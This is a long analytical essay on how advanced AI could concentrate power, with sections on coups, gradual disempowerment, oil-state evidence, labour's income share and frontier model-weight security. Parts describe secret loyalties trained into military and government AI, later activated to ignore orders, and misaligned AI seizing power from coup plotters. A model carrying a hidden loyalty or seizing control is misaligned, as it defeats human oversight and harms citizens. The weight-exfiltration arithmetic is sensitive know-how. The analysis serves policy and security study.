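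Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours describes three routes to power through the armed forces. In one, a head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. In another, a hacker with much better tools than the defenders could take control of many systems at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking an automated army is especially tempting because a successful attacker gains the army's power as well as depriving the enemy of it.

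The remaining route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person. The head of an AI company might instruct its systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. The company could sell these models to the government, and eventually the models could run much of the administration and the army. The executive could then activate the loyalty or have the systems ignore certain orders. The executive wouldn't need to control every military unit. In several past coups a few battalions were enough, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

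Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Hadshar replies that past plotters had to recruit people, so this record is weaker evidence about a world in which they don't. That's fair, but plotters would still need an army that had automated much of its fighting strength under a command structure one person could capture. Officers, legislators and rival agencies would have reasons to object while this was happening. The argument is most persuasive if competition or war rushes them.

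Rival AI developers are another obstacle. Testers with models about as good as the plotter's have some chance of finding a secret loyalty, and a government with several suppliers can use one company's systems to check another's. A plot that relies on secret loyalties is therefore most plausible if one developer is far ahead, which depends on how much advantage even a short lead gives once AI speeds up research.

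Plotters also have to trust their AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning ones with goals of their own, to take power for themselves. The plotter has to give the systems enough power to overthrow a state, and can't easily use people to control them while doing so. This risk might deter a cautious executive, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

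The need for people to do physical work gives less protection against a coup than one might expect. Seizing a capital requires control of weapons, communications and a few offices, which a group could gain while most of the economy still ran on human labour. However, the new ruler would still depend on the people who operate power stations and drive food lorries. They could strike, and the ruler would need either their consent or enough force to compel them.

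According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, consolidation by people already in power is probably more plausible than a coup. Incumbents start with lawful authority over the army and the budget, and can extend it gradually.

### Loss of influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose power without anyone seeking it. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. A ministry automates its casework to save money, and an army automates because a hostile army is doing so. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they remove the people whose cooperation kept companies and governments responsive. AI profits also help pay for lobbying against any restriction.

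Elections would continue in this account, but politicians would use AI systems to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Voters can question an official, but the reasoning behind an automated decision might be too complicated for anyone to review without more AI. In an American version that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, parties choose candidates with the help of biased systems from big technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer jobless voters the most generous handouts. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment.

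The remaining checks and balances might not stop this. Governments regulate markets and public opinion constrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and culture. The example is weaker than they suggest, because governments eventually restricted tobacco over the industry's opposition, while it was still rich. It does show that checks can be slow, and if AI changes the economy within a few years, that delay could be enough to allow lasting damage.

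They have a better argument about redistribution. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, citizens have an income but depend on the state, which gains the economic leverage over them that they once had over it. This adds a political reason to the economic ones for preferring universal basic capital to a basic income, the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare. A government can cut a basic income in the next budget, but it would have to expropriate people to take back their capital.

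Competition among elites makes a coup harder, but it makes gradual disempowerment worse. A country or company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's role to work mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

The account is more vulnerable to the objection that people will remain useful. If hospitals, construction firms and armies still need large numbers of people, those people can still strike or resign, and the process will stop well before it is complete. The argument requires AI to be good enough at nearly all jobs that employers do better without people, though it doesn't require AI to be superhuman.

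*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) mentions the more hopeful possibility that AI could strengthen confidence in democratic government by creating wealth and improving health and education. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they expect that citizens might well enjoy lower crime and better services while losing the ability to change anything. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on how much people value having a say for its own sake, and on what happens when the system's aims differ from theirs.

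Concentrated control of AI might not benefit any elite. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems that no person effectively directs. The systems' owners might stay rich for a time, but like voters, they would be only nominally in charge of something they no longer understood.

### States that stop investing in people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people generate taxes and profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Schools, roads and reliable courts make citizens more productive, so a state that depends on their taxes has a reason to provide them. If revenue comes from AI instead, that reason disappears, much as it does in countries that depend on oil. They call this the intelligence curse. It could be stronger than the oil version, because a state never runs out of AI and because oil still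 requires some people to extract it.

Drago and Laine argue that nobody with money will have an incentive to fund schools with human teachers, even if, as people often argue, parents will always want them. They also suggest watching corporate taxes for early signs of the curse. If states come to depend on AI companies, these taxes should make up a much larger share of government revenue than they did in 2022, when they averaged 11.5% across the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies.

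Selectorate theory suggests that the argument skips a step, because AI revenue would have to weaken the vote before the curse could take hold in a democracy. In the worked example, a democratic leader funds the health programme because the coalition has more than 100,000 members. A leader who needs 500,001 votes would still do best by paying for health care, whether the $1 billion came from wages, oil or a tax on data centres.

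Revenue from AI could make repression more attractive to governments that already fear their people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, study leaders who face a threat of revolution. These leaders can appease potential rebels with more public goods, or they can suppress freedom of assembly and information so that rebels have trouble organising. Their choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Suppression reduces tax revenue if it makes taxpayers less productive, but a ruler whose revenue comes from AI would lose very little.

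Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape. They also cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the political damage. So the essay's opening claim, that powerful actors will stop caring about regular people, is too broad for countries where votes still decide who governs.

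Even there, some kinds of spending might fall. A degree that no longer leads to a job is worth less to both voters and the treasury, and voters might prefer the cash. A state could then invest less in people's skills without treating them worse.

Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that people in an autocracy could still win concessions by threatening revolt. The ruler's underlying incentive to neglect them would remain, the ruler could withdraw any concession later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might make an uprising hopeless. The third reason is by far the strongest. Rulers could always have withdrawn concessions, but many rights that people won by threatening trouble have lasted, in part because the threat remained credible. With drones and automated informers, it would no longer be credible.

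Drago and Laine concede that robots lag behind software and that people might earn money from manual jobs for a while. How long depends on how quickly robots improve, which they address mostly by extrapolating from recent progress.

### If citizens have AI too

All three accounts assume that AI strengthens the few more than the many. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI let everyone do far more, she might not worry about concentration. She expects rich people and large organisations to pull ahead because they can buy more computing power and will get the best systems earlier. Open-weight models only partly address this concern, because a citizen can download the same model as a government but has fewer chips to run it on.

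Another difficulty is that widely available AI makes people more capable without making the ruler need them more. People have leverage when they can withhold something the ruler needs. A nurse who stays at home deprives the state of her work, but a state with its own AI loses nothing when a citizen switches off hers.

80,000 Hours suggests that AI could also make government more transparent and make it easier to gather the preferences of millions of people for more direct forms of democracy. Citizens could use AI to read a budget, or to notice that a new military contract puts one official in command of everything. The value of this advice depends on whether the AI serves the user's interests, though, and Hadshar worries that AI advisers will subtly favour the companies that built them. Open weights matter here because users can keep a model that its developer can't quietly alter, and independent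 researchers can examine it.

### Premises about AI and premises about institutions

These arguments depend partly on three technical conditions. AI must be able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, including the physical part. It must obey whoever commands it. And the best systems must remain under the control of a few people, or at least run on chips that few people own. For a coup, these conditions need to hold only in the army and a few key offices, but obedience must be almost perfect. Gradual disempowerment can happen without obedient AI, while the intelligence curse requires AI to automate nearly the whole economy.

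Other premises are about institutions, and better AI wouldn't make them true. Somebody has to decide whether a military system answers to the president or to the law, whether auditors may inspect it for secret loyalties, and whether a legislature gets access to models as good as the executive's. 80,000 Hours proposes measures of this kind, but they can also shift the danger. Stricter government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes a takeover by executives harder but a takeover by officials easier.

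*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to rules about who commands an automated army. Soldiers, civil servants and AI engineers can demand such rules most effectively while their employers still need their work.

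## Statistics and history: wages, ownership and oil states

Employers still need people's work, but American workers already receive a smaller share of what they produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 52.7% of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026.

### Labour's share of American income

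From the Second World War until early this century, workers' share stayed at roughly 60–65%, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and then it dropped. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. The chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The comparison is approximate because the figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 publication and the bureau revises its series. Even so, well over half of the fall came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

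Workers' share is even lower on a broader measure, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and the measure counts none of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

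Wages have kept rising meanwhile, because the share also depends on productivity and prices:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 1.8%. Labour's share of output falls whenever businesses raise their prices by more than 1.8%. After consumer inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7%. Owners did far better, as profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. If labour still received the same share of output as in 2000, total pay would be about 21% higher.

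### The dispute over causes

Economists disagree about why labor's share of income fell, and part of the disagreement is about what to count as labor income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin concluded that about a third of the fall up to that point came from how statisticians estimate the wages of self-employed people, whose income mixes pay with profit.

The usual figures also count depreciation as capital income, even though a firm that spends $1 million a year replacing worn-out computers is no richer for it. Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), which covers the United States and other large rich economies. He found that capital's net share had risen since 1948, but the whole long-run increase came from housing. In other industries the share had fallen until the 1970s and then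 recovered. Rognlie concluded that theories about the accumulation of machines explain little of this, and he took rising markups (the gap between prices and costs) more seriously as a possible explanation. Wossnig cites the result as a warning to anyone modelling automation.

It is a good warning about Piketty's account of ever-growing capital, but housing can explain only a limited part of the fall in the American figures from 63.9% to 52.7%, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves the rental value of owner-occupied homes out of business output.

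Markups could account for more of the fall in labor's share of output. Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) estimated what American corporations would have had to pay for their capital at market rates of return between 1984 and 2014. That cost also fell as a share of output, while pure profit, the income left after paying for workers and capital, grew. If spending had simply shifted from workers to machines, capital's share should have risen. Critics reply that some of this profit may be a return on software, brands and other assets that statisticians measure badly.

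The best evidence on the effects of automation comes from comparing places. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points. However, there were too few robots in those years to explain most of the national decline.

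The cause of the fall in the labour share matters for an elite's prospects. If high markups caused it, new competitors could bring the share back up, and copying AI models would help. Competition would do much less to reverse a fall caused by machines replacing people.

AI has probably contributed little so far to the fall in workers' share of income. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, says the share was falling before the AI boom but expects AI to speed up the decline, even if it replaces no one. Data centres use enormous amounts of capital and employ few people, and they divert investment from housing and factories, which employ more. He expects this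 to slow wage growth but probably not to cause mass unemployment.

Minniti and colleagues (2025), cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. They measured AI development by patents. Each doubling of a region's AI patenting was associated with a labour share roughly 0.5% to 1.6% lower, which is 0.25 to 0.8 percentage points if labour receives about half of income. Patents show where people invent AI, which may not be where employers use it, and regions that patent a lot differ from others in many ways. The finding supports the direction of the effect predicted by the theory but gives little indication of its eventual size.

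### Who owns the assets

Wealth in the United States is far more concentrated than income. The highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of income in 2024, according to a July speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (Federal Reserve, 2026). The richest tenth hold 59% of wealth, the richest thousandth hold 15%, and the poorer half hold less than 3%.

Company shares are even more concentrated. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine a household survey with national balance sheets, the richest 1% of households owned about half of all household-held shares and mutual funds in 2025. The richest tenth owned close to nine-tenths, and the poorer half owned about 1%. In the Fed's 2022 survey, 58% of families owned some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but the typical holding is too small to replace a salary.

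The leading AI companies have a more unusual mix of owners. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would hold about 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In March 2025, the New York Times reported on court filings showing that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, its competitor. Shares issued since then may have changed these percentages.

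Only a little of this ownership reaches ordinary savers. If American households owned all of Microsoft in the same proportions as they own shares in general, the poorer half of the country would have held about 0.3% of OpenAI through Microsoft's stake.

At AI companies, too, share ownership is a poor guide to who could decide what the most capable models do, because rights to income and control can be held separately. Google's stake in Anthropic carried no votes, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors even though its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares but appoints its board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, own a small minority of shares in its parent company, Alphabet, but hold just over half of the voting power because their shares carry extra votes.

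Whether automation leaves households better off may depend on who owns the profits from it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates households that differ in skill and wealth and can't insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. If a few people own the profits from automation, low-skilled workers are highly exposed to it, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete, total consumption is lower than it would be without automation. With broader ownership, bigger productivity gains and less obsolescence, it is higher. Rough American data on AI adoption, investment and shareholding place the economy near the boundary between these outcomes. But Bayraktar chose several of the important parameters to illustrate a scenario, so this result mostly means that automation could either raise or lower total consumption.

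### Jobs in late 2026

The most widely quoted numbers come from Goldman Sachs, whose economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). They also estimated that data-centre construction employment had grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally.

Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because their periods and methods differ. The layoff count includes only announced cuts that a company attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also include cuts that AI didn't cause, since a struggling company may prefer to tell investors about AI than about weak sales. The construction figure isn't a headcount, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

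The 208,000 layoffs over 42 months average about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman's own modelling, which is meant to include missing hires as well, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The number of announced layoffs also varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but 1,265 in October.

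The clearest damage is to young people. Unemployment among young tech workers now exceeds the rate for tech workers overall. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than otherwise expected. Goldman also sees losses in marketing, graphic design and customer service. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Goldman described the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". However, a Goldman memo in October reported signs of such effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

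Goldman expects larger job losses later. In Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs argues that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If he is right, the mild figures for 2026 understate how many jobs employers could already do without. This is a projection, however, and a recession would also cause layoffs unrelated to AI, making it harder to tell which ones AI caused.

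### Why the figures don't test full automation

The claim that owners of capital would receive nearly all income applies to an economy in which machines no longer need people. The American economy is nowhere near that. The Census Bureau finds that only 25% of workplaces use AI in any business function. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) notes that most studies of jobs predate autonomous AI agents. Those studies find that overall employment is stable but junior hiring is down in industries exposed to AI. Some also find that AI raises the productivity of inexperienced staff most, but this result comes from people using AI as a tool and may not carry over to systems that run a whole process.

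The construction boom is good evidence that the old relationship between capital and labour still holds. Investors who want more AI hardware have to hire electricians and steelworkers to build data centres, whereas under full automation robots would do that work.

Stable employment is weaker evidence than it seems. While machines can do most of a job but not all of it, the people who do the rest may become more valuable, and wages could hold up until shortly before machines can do the last tasks too. A record-low labour share is just as inconclusive, because markups could cause it without any automation.

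A return on capital that stayed high while companies added machines but no workers would be stronger evidence. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that returns outside finance were unusually high up to early 2026. But they jumped around the time of the pandemic, before the AI boom, and strong market power would also raise them.

### What oil did to governments

No government has yet drawn most of its revenue from AI, so Drago and Laine's argument that such a state would neglect its people relies on the example of oil states. Political scientists still disagree about oil states after decades of study.

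In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared the democracy scores of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 with their oil exports as a share of the economy. After he accounted for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier, countries that depended more on oil were less democratic. The pattern was not limited to the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect.

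Ross also found some support for three possible mechanisms. Governments with oil money taxed people lightly and spent freely, which reduced public demand for a say in government. They spent more on their armed forces. Their people moved more slowly into industrial and service jobs, which tend to make people harder to rule without consent.

Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil. A dictator who ruins the rest of the economy will also make his country look dependent on oil, even if the oil did no political harm. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore used records going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also compared these countries with neighbours that lacked such resources.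 They found no such effect, and in many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. They attribute this change to governments in developing countries seizing control of their oil during the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took most of the profit, so oil did little to help rulers. This account fits the evidence better than either a permanent curse or none, although the result is a little less convincing because the dividing date was chosen after the dispute began.

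Other researchers looked for variation that governments don't control. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the timing and size of oil discoveries. Finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. The estimates became less precise when Tsui measured discoveries per person, arguably the better measure of how much a ruler can spend on each subject.

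In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each country with its own past and found that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival would-be dictators, rather than from democracy. Oil-rich dictators spent more on their armies, which may have discouraged coups. This suggests that if an autocrat controlled advanced AI, other members of the elite might be the first to lose their leverage.

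Taken together, the studies make it fairly likely that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but they are much weaker evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. It had a constitution from 1814, a government answerable to parliament from 1884, and votes for all men and women by 1913. When prospectors found the first big oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969, Norway already had competitive elections, honest courts and a civil service used to collecting taxes. The state took most of the profit through a state oil company and a tax rate that reached 78%, and in 1990 parliament created a fund to save the money. A later rule limits what governments normally spend from the fund to its expected return, now estimated at 3% a year.

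Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik tested the general point in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). Across 87 countries, natural resources were associated with slower economic growth where institutions made it profitable to grab wealth, and the harm shrank as institutions improved. Only 15 of the countries had institutions good enough to cancel it out.

Venezuela, by contrast, was a dictatorship when large-scale oil production began in the 1920s. It did not become a democracy until 1958, and it lost that democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

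The Norwegian case is encouraging for rich democracies, but it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people, which is the hardest part of the AI problem. Withdrawals from Norway's oil fund pay for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget, and most of the rest comes from taxing an economy in which Norwegians work. Norway's institutions may have survived oil partly because the government still needed its people.

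### Where the comparison with AI fails

Oil revenue lets a Saudi king do without income tax, but he still needs people to command his tanks and run his ministries. AI might do that work as well. In this respect the evidence from oil states understates the danger, because every ruler in it still depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

In other respects, the comparison with oil states overstates how easily a government could live on AI profits. An oil field sits inside one country's borders, where the government can take it over. AI profits go first to private companies, most of them American, and a government has to tax those companies before it can spend the money. Most countries have no leading AI developer to tax. They resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, whose profits went abroad, or countries with no oil at all.

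AI companies also depend on imported chips and on customers with money to spend. Oil exporters sell to foreigners, so they can stay rich while their own people are poor. A government that relied on AI revenue from its own economy would have more reason to care whether people there could afford to buy things, at least until companies and machines did most of the buying.

The largest difference is that AI models can be copied, unlike oil fields. Oil stays valuable because its supply is limited and producers can hold some back, whereas income from a model mostly disappears once others can copy it. Barr made a similar point about the American economy, according to Reuters. He said that with continued competition, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", but that without it, the gains would go increasingly to the owners of a handful of winning companies. Data centres and chips are closer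 to oil, since they are scarce, expensive and hard to move. A state that lived on AI revenue would therefore be safest if it controlled the hardware. It could count on income from the models only while it, or the companies it taxed, kept others from copying them.

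## Security assessments: keeping model weights secret

To profit from a closed model or keep sole control of it, its owners must prevent others from copying its weights, a file of a few terabytes. Those who want a copy range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, so calling a model "secure" means little without saying against whom. Most people in the field specify this using the five security levels that RAND published in 2024.

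### How RAND made its scale

RAND's researchers reviewed the public record of past attacks and interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff and six other senior people from frontier AI companies, and six government specialists in national security. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Besides hacking, these include break-ins, bribery, attacks through suppliers, and job applicants who secretly work for someone else.

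The researchers listed a method if they found a real case of its use. For methods too new or too secret to have a public record, they relied on the experts. The experts scored each method's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose defences to match. The scores show roughly where opinion centred, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

Each score refers to a single attempt against an ordinary technology company with basic security. Real attackers can try again. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success and there are 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

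1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but disagreed much more about states, supply chains and spies. RAND suspects it has underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They may well be right, but the assessment of the most capable attackers therefore depends on testimony that outsiders can't check.

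| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
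| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

Adding layers of security can make theft much less likely. If the layers fail independently, an attacker with an even chance of getting past each one would get past two layers a quarter of the time, but eight layers only once in 256 attempts. The layers may not be independent, however, because an insider with the right permissions might pass several at once. Eight layers around the main copy also don't protect a second copy on a less secure machine.

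In 2024, RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to reach. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

In its scale, RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. It warns that companies would find it much harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. A government with legal authority over a developer may not need to steal anything, as the Trump administration showed when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Even at SL5, a model's owners would be exposed to their own government.

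### How well developers do now

The newest assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic about halfway up the scale. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither was fully at that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

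Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but the company had already acknowledged in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could defend against such attackers. Because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, Anthropic's report suggests that it may not have fully reached SL3.

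Security has probably improved slowly. Lisa Thiergart, in her May 2025 talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Her estimate was informal, so comparing it with the December 2026 ratings shows only that the companies are unlikely to have improved greatly between those dates. Meanwhile, their models have become far more valuable to steal.

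AI labs are hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and should be required to.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) offers an economic reason for the shortfall. Each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A company has strong commercial reasons to stop criminals, competitors and angry employees, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. It loses less money if a foreign army secretly runs a copy of its model, because the army would not have been a customer. This may explain why the leading companies have ended up near SL3.

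### What SL5 would require

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. In March 2026 the group published a first draft of detailed requirements. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

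The design centres on a "weight enclave", a sealed group of machines in a single building. The enclave contains the model and every system that has to read its weights, including those for training and inference. Researchers work on a larger network around the enclave and send requests to it. Neither network connects to the internet. The enclave's machines run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

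The other controls resemble those used in buildings that hold state secrets. Shielding blocks stray radio signals, entrances have interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected area, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the model. The AI chips must keep data encrypted except while computing with it, so that someone who controls the host computer can't read the weights.

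Developers can't add most of these protections quickly. Shielded buildings and new chip features take years to plan and build. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks. Developers therefore have to persuade chipmakers to change their designs long before the new chips are needed. This gives chip companies some influence over how well anyone else can protect a model.

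Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If that schedule and the construction schedule both hold, the models most worth stealing could exist before the buildings meant to protect them are finished.

The draft also leaves some hard problems open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. It is unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a capable state. That doubt has grown since 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The draft already forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires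 staff to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. These rules now look prudent, but they could make training one model across several sites impractical.

The commercial cost may be even greater. The draft allows no publicly accessible systems on an SL5 network, so a developer couldn't sell ordinary access to a model running there. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this matters less once a model earns more by doing research for its owner than by answering customers' questions. Even so, the strictest protection best suits a developer that keeps its best model to itself. It would have to make its money from discoveries, better products or the next model, and outsiders might not know what it had.

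### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size makes it easier to guard. The time a thief needs to send it out over a network is

time = file size ÷ rate at which data can leave

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes. A link that carries one gigabit per second would transfer them in just over three hours. If a hardware device let only 10 gigabytes a day out of the building, the transfer would take 140 days, even with nothing else using the connection. A thief who took only a tenth of that allowance to hide in normal traffic would need nearly four years.

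The draft standard requires a hardware cap of this kind but lets each developer choose the figure. A cap works even when nobody has noticed the intrusion. A delay of several months also helps, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Compression would shorten the delay, and researchers have tested how far a thief could shrink stolen weights. A cap does not stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, so the standard relies on controlled entrances and a rule that nobody may be alone in the protected area.

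RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether caps on outgoing data are practical. Some thought caps would prevent theft with little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Their practicality depends largely on how much a model has to send out. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a day is 2.5 billion tokens of plain text. That would give a thousand researchers 2.5 million tokens each, which is plenty for most purposes, but ten million customers would get only 250 tokens each, or about 190 words.

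A company with that many customers could set a higher cap or serve them from more data centres, and either would help a thief. If 14 data centres each held a copy of the same model and had the same 10-gigabyte cap, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different slice from each and finish in 10 days.

The cap also has to let the model's answers through, and the 1,000 or so answers that can be enough for distillation would be a tiny part of a day's allowance.

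### Why a model in use is harder to guard

A model is useful only when its weights are on running chips, and customers expect it to be available online at all hours. The developer therefore can't just keep the weights on a disconnected drive in a safe. RAND lists five settings that may need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, public access, and machines on customers' premises. Each setting adds software, suppliers, and people whose work brings them near the weights.

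Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its own staff used Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Contractors also have access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

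Those contractors received the model's answers without getting access to its weights. Miles Brundage bases much of his case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* on this difference. He argues that almost nobody, including most researchers at the companies, needs to read the weights directly. They can question the model, and fine-tune it when they need to, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. He compares weights with the private keys that protect internet commerce. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

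The comparison between model weights and signing keys works for theft of the weights file but is weaker for theft of the model's abilities. A well-designed digital signature reveals practically nothing about the key that made it, but every answer from a model can help train an imitator. A developer could therefore keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose part of their value.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Copy-resistant interfaces reduce this conflict by letting more people work with a model while limiting how many can copy its weights.

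### Why know-how is harder to contain

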